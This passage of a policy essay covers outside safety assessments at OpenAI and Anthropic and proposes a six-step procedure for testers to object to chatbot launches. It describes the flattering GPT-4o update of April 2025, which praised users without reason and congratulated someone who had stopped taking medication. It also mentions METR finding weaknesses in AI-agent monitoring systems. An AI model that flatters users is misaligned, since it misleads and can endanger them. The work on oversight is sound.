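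| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs. Outside testers have usually had less access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support the objection. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

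Apollo won some useful rights over publication. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain publicly how the cuts weaken its report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the pilot.

For unquantified concerns, the rule on conversations with staff matters most. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But Apollo may be unable to independently establish an employee's sense that something is wrong with a model, so it would need OpenAI's agreement to publish that concern. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

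OpenAI's announcement includes a protocol for oversight and dispute resolution, and Apollo's freedom to describe its limits gives it some leverage if a dispute drags on. None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a launch. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. This is standard practice for security holes, since early publication would help attackers, but a delay would leave users of a chatbot already in use unaware of the fault.

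### Anthropic's arrangement and a proposed route upward

Anthropic gave METR broader terms in October 2026, which The Wall Street Journal describes as "employee-like access" to hardware, offices, internal tools and systems. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, which it thought too likely to leak. Anthropic employees can therefore talk to METR by default, whereas at OpenAI only employees on an approved list can. A worried employee would find Anthropic's rule much easier to use, but it excludes model design, the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak.

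METR's work so far suggests that investigators given access to either company will find problems. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. On 22 October METR published similar results from three weeks inside OpenAI, after OpenAI redacted some of them. The earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was more limited. Investigators had six days on site, could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. According to NPR, a November 2026 METR report on how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's own research led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

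*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the policy institute GovAI and elsewhere, proposes a fuller procedure for findings that a company does not act on.

1. The developer names a senior employee responsible for safety, who must review the assessors' findings and oversee the response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
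3. Particularly serious concerns go to a government body if the first two steps fail. The authors expect this step to come as the practice matures.

Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and control the text. They would tell readers when a redaction affects a conclusion. The developer would publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt and then report on its progress. If it refuses a request for information, it would have to give the assessors a reason. This arrangement combines escalation with a duty to answer, much like the one between the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the energy secretary.

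Charnock and colleagues wrote about the dangers of AI that developers use internally, so their proposal would need some changes to suit a chatbot update. Quarterly reports would come too late for most launches. The third step also requires an agency with the legal power and expertise to judge the dispute, and none is an obvious choice for a complaint about tone. The first two steps could work for any product if assessors may report doubts they cannot prove.

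OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model, which no other part of the programme announced in November examines directly.

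## What the cases share, and a dissent procedure for AI launches built from them

OpenAI has not said how much weight a doubt about an ordinary launch should carry. Other organisations have spent years writing rules for this. The table compares nine procedures, including the channel OpenAI offers its own staff.

| Case | Who may object | What the objector writes | Who answers, and by when | Does work pause? | Who can override | What becomes public |
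|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | Team members | A memo written jointly with the other side | The next level of management, with no fixed deadline | Not necessarily | Each higher level, up to the Administrator | No regular publication |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | The disagreement, its consequences and alternatives | The head of the responsible office, with a goal of 11–21 business days | No | The Executive Director or the Commission | The case file, if the objector asks and managers agree |
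| Toyota's andon cord | Any worker on the line | Nothing | A team leader, within the work cycle | Yes, if the problem outlasts the cycle | The team leader | No regular publication |
| Virginia Mason's alerts | Any employee | A short report, by phone or online | A safety specialist and managers, within a day to a week | Yes | Only the board can close a red alert | Totals |
| British ministerial directions | The department's accounting officer | Advice that the spending fails a test | The minister, with no deadline | Yes, until the minister signs | The minister | The letters, unless confidential |
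| Defense nuclear board | The board | A formal recommendation | The energy secretary, in 45 to 90 days | No | The secretary, or the president if the threat is imminent | The recommendation and the reply |
| FDA clinical hold | The FDA's reviewing division | The deficiencies, within 30 days | The company, after which the FDA has 30 days to reply | Yes, until the FDA lifts it | The FDA | Usually nothing from the FDA |
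| Meta's Oversight Board (policy advice) | The board | A recommendation | Meta, within 60 days | No | Meta | The recommendation and the reply |
| OpenAI's safety concerns | Employees | A report, which may be anonymous | Compliance, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons | No | The company's leaders | Nothing |

In most of these cases, someone can overrule the objector. The main exceptions are the FDA, which judges its own objections, and Virginia Mason's red alerts, which need the board's approval to close. The rules differ most on whether work stops. Toyota and Virginia Mason let one worker stop it with very little paperwork, and both pay for staff who are free to respond at once, which makes a pause easier to accept. NASA and the NRC require a reasoned case and let work continue while managers consider it, so a slow answer does less damage. OpenAI's channel neither pauses work nor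 sets a deadline.

### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure combines these rules for ordinary launches, including updates too small to fall under a frontier safety framework. No developer is known to use the whole procedure. The time limits are guesses that a developer should revise once it has its own figures.

1. Anyone who reviewed the update may write a one-page objection before the launch. The page describes what the person saw and attaches about five example transcripts. It also says whether the person would stop the launch if the decision were theirs, and what finding would change their mind. It needs no number and no diagnosis.
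2. Before testing begins, the company names the manager who will both answer objections and approve the launch. It also names an investigator from outside the launch team. The manager's superior gets a copy of every objection.
3. An objection from someone who would stop the launch holds up the release, but no other work, for two working days. The hold then lapses. An executive outside the launch team may extend it once, by up to three working days, with written reasons.
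4. During the hold, the investigator checks how common the behaviour in the transcripts is.
5. If the objection still stands and the manager wants to launch, he or she signs a page of reasons. The page covers what the check found, what remains unknown and which signs of trouble would lead to a rollback. The objector and the manager's superior receive it before the launch.
6. About six weeks after the launch, someone who had no part in the decision compares the objection with what happened and records who was right.

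The objector's hold lapses after two days, or five with an extension, but the update still cannot go out until the manager has answered the objection on the signed page. Otherwise a manager could say nothing for two days and then launch.

### The objection and the people who handle it

Many testers who could not meet NASA's standard of a clear and sound rationale could still complete this page, because transcripts are evidence even without a number. The line about what would change the objector's mind is a more demanding version of NASA's ban on unyielding opposition. A tester might write, "I would drop this if the praise is no more common than in January's version," so the investigator knows what to look for. A tester who can't write this line may need help, and the investigator's first job is to provide it, much as Goddard's technical authorities are supposed to mediate before anyone files.

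Not everyone in the company should be able to hold up a launch. Under the NRC's rules for draft documents, only the author, contributors, reviewers and people whose agreement the document needs may formally object, though others can ask for permission to do so. The person due to sign may also invite someone who has disagreed informally to record the disagreement on the form. A launch manager could do the same when someone says in a meeting that a model feels slightly off. If objectors fear the consequences, the NRC lets a manager act as their surrogate and receive the answer on their behalf.

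Charnock and colleagues also recommend that AI companies name one senior person to deal with findings from outside assessors. They argue that this is a light requirement and stops a concern from staying inside the team under review, but they warn that this person may want to play down findings that would be expensive to act on, or may lack the authority to act. Launch managers have this conflict of interest because they usually have a release date to meet. The procedure still requires them to respond, because they will be accountable for what they sign, but it assigns the investigation to someone else and notifies their superior.

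Goodwill may be enough to get a problem fixed when any engineer can confirm it. Anthropic fixed one such bug in its monitoring of AI agents less than a day after METR found it, although METR's report describes no formal process for escalating findings. A tester's impression of a model's manner is less persuasive, so it needs more support from formal rules.

### The hold and the check

Mowshowitz's rule that a company must explain what feels off before it launches has no time limit. Charnock and colleagues weigh fixed and open-ended periods for assessments. A fixed period lets everybody plan, but it discourages people from following up a surprise near the end. An open-ended period allows for surprises, but the two sides may disagree about when they have enough evidence. The compromises they offer include an open-ended review with a maximum length and one that is extended only if both sides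 agree.

METR and Redwood's visit to OpenAI shows that extensions can help. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to more visits to clear up questions. In a launch dispute, though, requiring mutual agreement would let the manager refuse every extension, so the procedure lets an executive outside the launch team decide. Similarly, an NRC office that wants more time to decide a differing professional opinion must ask the director of a different office.

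Time limits also get extended under pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a reactor whose licence let it run for up to 10 days with one of its emergency diesel generators out of action. The generator was too badly damaged to repair in that time, so the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC approved, and some of its staff filed formal objections. That limit protected the public from the operator, whereas the time limit on a launch hold mostly keeps an objector from delaying the schedule. Either limit becomes meaningless if extensions are routine, so the procedure allows only one extension.

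Nuclear News reports that the NRC now puts more resources into objections that its screening tool ranks as more significant for safety. Nobody can rank an unquantified concern on the first day, so this procedure gives every objection two days of investigation and bases any extension on what the investigator finds.

The check can be quite simple.

1. The investigator and the objector write one sentence describing the suspected pattern, such as "praises the user's idea without giving a reason".
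2. They agree what result would confirm it, before anyone sees any results.
3. The investigator collects 100 prompts like those in the transcripts and has three models answer each one: the new version, the version in use and one about six months old.
4. Judges who don't know which model wrote which answer mark whether the pattern is present. They do not say which answer they prefer, since they may like flattery as much as users do.

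At a minute each, the 300 answers take one judge five hours, so two days is enough. Including the older model matters because the version in use may have the same fault. But the check can easily miss something uncommon. If the pattern appears in 1% of answers, there is a 37% chance that 100 answers contain no example. The check will also miss most harm that builds up over weeks. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI argued that real use often reveals subtle changes in tone, and that is probably true of many faults.

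### The override and the later review

A signed override leaves the decision with managers, who accept a risk on behalf of other people. NASA (2023) requires the responsible manager to accept a safety risk formally and, where human safety is involved, also requires agreement from the people who will face the danger or someone who speaks for them. Astronauts can give that agreement, but hundreds of millions of chatbot users can't. A developer could come closer to getting it by attaching a condition to the override, such as releasing the update first to volunteers who know about the doubt, or mentioning the doubt in the release notes. OpenAI has already promised to do both in some form.

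Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish their reasons for declining an assessor's recommendation, and suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. Full publication would suit few launch disputes, because the transcripts may come from private conversations and the reasons may describe how the company trains its models. A better fit is the proposal by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, that developers publish short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Their list of disclosures includes a company's channels for reporting incidents and its planned responses to worrying model behaviour. They concede that a summary cannot remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they read.

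For launches, a quarterly public summary could list how many objections testers filed, how many led to a hold, how many were overridden by managers, and how many later proved right. The last figure depends on the review in step six. The NRC sets completion dates for any action that follows from an objection, and it may formally recognise employees whose objections proved valuable. A developer could easily copy both practices.

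The review should cover a few updates that drew no objection as well as the disputed ones, because testers may miss some faults entirely. Evidence would still build up slowly, since a developer that releases 40 updates a year may see only two or three with a hidden fault. The developer could learn faster by occasionally giving testers a version with a deliberate fault, which it would never release, and counting how many object. Testers would need to know that this sometimes happens, or they may stop trusting the exercise.

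### When a hold is worthwhile

The procedure's value depends on how often testers are right and how much is lost by holding a launch. All the figures below are invented because no developer has published real ones.

Suppose 1,000 updates reach the testers and 50 of them have a fault that the other tests missed. The testers object to 60% of the faulty updates, which is 30, and to 10% of the 950 sound ones, which is 95. Of the 125 updates they object to, 30 (24%) are faulty, so about three objections in four are mistaken.

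As with stops on an assembly line, a hold is worthwhile when the share of true alarms is greater than *C*/*H*, where *C* is the loss from a hold and *H* is the harm avoided when it uncovers a real fault. If the share of true alarms is 0.24, *H* must be more than 1/0.24, or about 4.2, times *C* when the check always finds the fault, and more than about 8.3 times *C* when it finds only half of the faults.

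Other figures are easy to try if the calculation uses odds. Before anyone objects, the odds that an update is faulty are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. These testers are six times as likely to object to a faulty update as to a sound one, so an objection raises the odds to 6 to 19, which is again 24%. Each row of the table changes only one assumption. The last two columns give thresholds for the harm from a faulty release, as a multiple of the loss from a hold. Holding is the better choice when the harm is above the threshold.

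| Assumption | Share of disputed updates that are faulty | Check always finds the fault | Check finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 24% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Only 1% of updates are faulty | 6% | 17.5 | 35 |
| 10% of updates are faulty | 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Testers object to 90% of faulty updates | 32% | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Testers object to 30% of sound updates | 10% | 10.5 | 21 |
| Testers object to 2% of sound updates | 61% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
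| Two testers object independently | 65% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| A rollback would avoid three quarters of the harm | 24% | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Avoiding false alarms can matter more than catching extra faults. Raising the share of faults that testers catch from 60% to 90% lowers the threshold from 4.2 to 3.1, while cutting their false alarm rate from 10% to 2% instead lowers it to 1.6. A second objection also adds a lot, but only if the second tester formed it independently. Two testers who have been talking on Slack all week count for little more than one, so testers should write their pages before they compare notes.

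The rollback row applies only to faults that somebody notices quickly.

A clean check should reassure people less than they might expect. If the check finds half the faults, it uncovers 15 of the 30 faulty updates. The other 15 remain among the 110 that passed, so about 14% of passed updates are still faulty, almost three times the rate for updates in general. The override should state this remaining risk. A second hold would find perhaps half of the remaining 15, even if the investigator looked in a new way, and would be worthwhile only if *H* were at least about 15 times *C*. This smaller benefit is a reason to let the hold lapse unless the first two days turned up something worth pursuing.

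*H* is hard to estimate for a concern that nobody can measure, so it may be easier to think in days. Suppose a day with a faulty update does as much harm as a day with a sound one does good. A two-day hold then loses two days of good. Under the starting figures, the hold is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise have stayed in use for more than about eight days, or about 17 days if the check finds only half the faults. If a day with the fault does ten times as much harm, the 17-day threshold falls to less than two days.

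If testers object a week before the planned release, the two days overlap with other work. *C* is then mostly the investigator's time, so a hold can be worthwhile even when testers are usually wrong.

### Replaying the April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025. Nobody outside the company knows when its testers raised their doubts, so suppose they filed an objection on Monday 21 April. The hold would have covered Tuesday and Wednesday without moving the release date.

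In a good outcome, a tester attaches five answers full of over-the-top praise and writes that such praise should be no more common than in a version from the previous autumn. On Tuesday the investigator collects prompts about business ideas and personal troubles. By Wednesday evening the judges have found unearned praise in 30 of 100 answers from the new version, 15 from the version in use and 5 from the old one (these figures are also invented). The manager postpones the release, and engineers look at the reward based on users' ratings. The check also shows that the version already in use flatters people, which nobody had filed an objection about. The procedure could not force OpenAI to act on that evidence, and the decision would have been harder because withdrawing the version in use meant giving up its gains in mathematics and coding.

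In the bad outcome, the page is vaguer, with a complaint that the tone is off and some mildly gushing answers attached. The investigator tests single questions with no conversation history. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make flattery worse in some cases, so a check without memory might understate the problem. The judges find the pattern in 8 answers from the new version and 7 from the current one. The manager signs a page stating that the check found no real difference and that users in the A/B test preferred the new version. The update goes out on Thursday, as it did in reality.

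The procedure could even have done some harm here, because staff who know that someone investigated the tone may dismiss the first complaints over the weekend. But the override would have listed those complaints as a sign of trouble, and someone would have been watching for them, so a rollback might have started on Saturday instead of Monday. In June the review would have recorded that the tester was right and that future checks need to include memory.

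It isn't clear that a two-day hold in April would have done more good than harm on average, because the update was in use for only about five days. Under the starting figures, and with a check that always finds the fault, a hold is worthwhile only if a day of the faulty update does at least about 1.7 times as much harm as a day of a sound one does good. If the check finds half the faults, the ratio rises to 3.3. Both ratios seem plausible for a model that congratulated someone who had stopped taking medication, but that is a judgement. The case for a hold would have been much stronger for the milder version before it, because that version had been the default for about a month.

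This replay is a weak test because the procedure was designed with the April update in mind. A better test would be for an investigator to run it on a dozen past updates, most of them harmless, without knowing which ones were harmless. Only the developers have the models and records to do that.

### Objections to the procedure

Testers could use the rules to delay launches they dislike, just as people threaten to file a dissent in what Hyde and colleagues count as churn. The Nuclear News account of the NRC's reforms quotes a similar complaint from Mike King, the agency's executive director, that many of the disputes slowing the agency down were "not all that safety significant". Congress had told the NRC to keep the effect of an objection on its schedules in proportion to the safety issue.

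A two-day hold limits the value of such a threat. Each update must also be limited to one hold, or five testers could file one after another and stop a launch for two weeks. Later objections would get an answer but no new hold, unless they contain significant new information. The NRC makes the same exception for issues it has already considered. With 40 updates a year and the starting figures above, a developer would face about five holds a year, or ten working days of delay if none of them overlapped with other work, which seems tolerable. However, a determined group could still object to every update, and a manager would have to write a page each time.

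Some testers may object to protect themselves, since they will look wiser than those who stayed silent if the launch goes badly. The British rule on ministerial directions deliberately uses this motive, but it works because asking for a direction is embarrassing and officials seldom do it. A one-page objection lacks that deterrent. If testers began to object to 90% of faulty updates and half of the sound ones, only 9% of disputed updates would be faulty. Even with a perfect check, a hold would then be worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty update were at least about 12 times the loss from the hold.

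One answer is to offer a smaller step. An NRC employee who doesn't want to endorse a draft can ask managers to remove their name. That doesn't start the formal process, but the supervisor must still tell the person signing about the disagreement. Testers could likewise record a doubt that doesn't start a hold and gets only a brief reply. NASA similarly told staff in 2007 that a choice they could live with was no ground for a formal dissent. Testers could be asked whether they would stop the launch over a doubt to decide which kind it is, and most people would hesitate to answer yes every time.

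The company should track how often objections from the whole group of testers prove correct, and use that rate to adjust the length of the hold. Scoring each tester would discourage honest objections as well as frivolous ones, because under the starting figures even competent testers are mistaken in three of every four objections.

Replies can become boilerplate, as they have for many British companies that depart from the corporate governance code. "We have considered the feedback and are satisfied with the model's performance" would fit any launch. The procedure makes boilerplate harder to write because the manager has to report a check of a stated pattern and name signs that would lead to a rollback. The objector could also add a line to the record saying whether the reply dealt with the concern. Someone has to read these records, or they would probably get shorter and vaguer each quarter,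 however the form was worded. A board committee could examine ten randomly chosen overrides a year, as could outside assessors if their terms allowed it.

Lawyers are likely to have the strongest objection, because a signed page stating that a manager knew about a possible harm and launched anyway would help anyone suing the company. Charnock and colleagues accept that sharing board minutes and incident reports with assessors can expose those documents to compelled disclosure, which may make developers reluctant to share them. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places where assessors can't see them. Testers might do the same if lawyers began to edit their objections.

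The record can also help a company. A developer that investigated a doubt for two days and wrote down sensible reasons for its decision is in a better position than one whose only record of the doubt is in a Slack channel. Whether the record helps or hurts more will depend on the case and the court. But the legal risk falls mainly on companies that override objections for poor reasons, and the rule is meant to make those decisions uncomfortable. It is reasonable to limit the page to what people saw and did, leaving out speculation about who is to blame. Assessors' contracts can require them to warn the company of a legal demand where the law permits, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material.

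Competition is the hardest pressure to design against. A rival that skips the hold launches two days sooner, and after this happens a few times, a manager may ask for an exception. Such pressure tends to weaken rules gradually, and the NRC's shorter targets for answering objections may prove to be an example. A developer could protect the hold by publishing its length and requiring the board's safety committee to approve any change.

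Charnock, Moreno and colleagues hope disclosure will make developers compete to look responsible, especially once one company has shown better practices in public. At first, the quarterly counts might have the opposite effect, because a company that reports 20 objections looks worse than a rival that reports none, although Ford's quiet assembly line suggests the rival may have the bigger problem. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on common definitions and publishing at the same time, or by giving the figures to a regulator in confidence. The reporting laws that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues discuss cover catastrophic and systemic risks, so reporting objections to a chatbot's tone would probably be voluntary.
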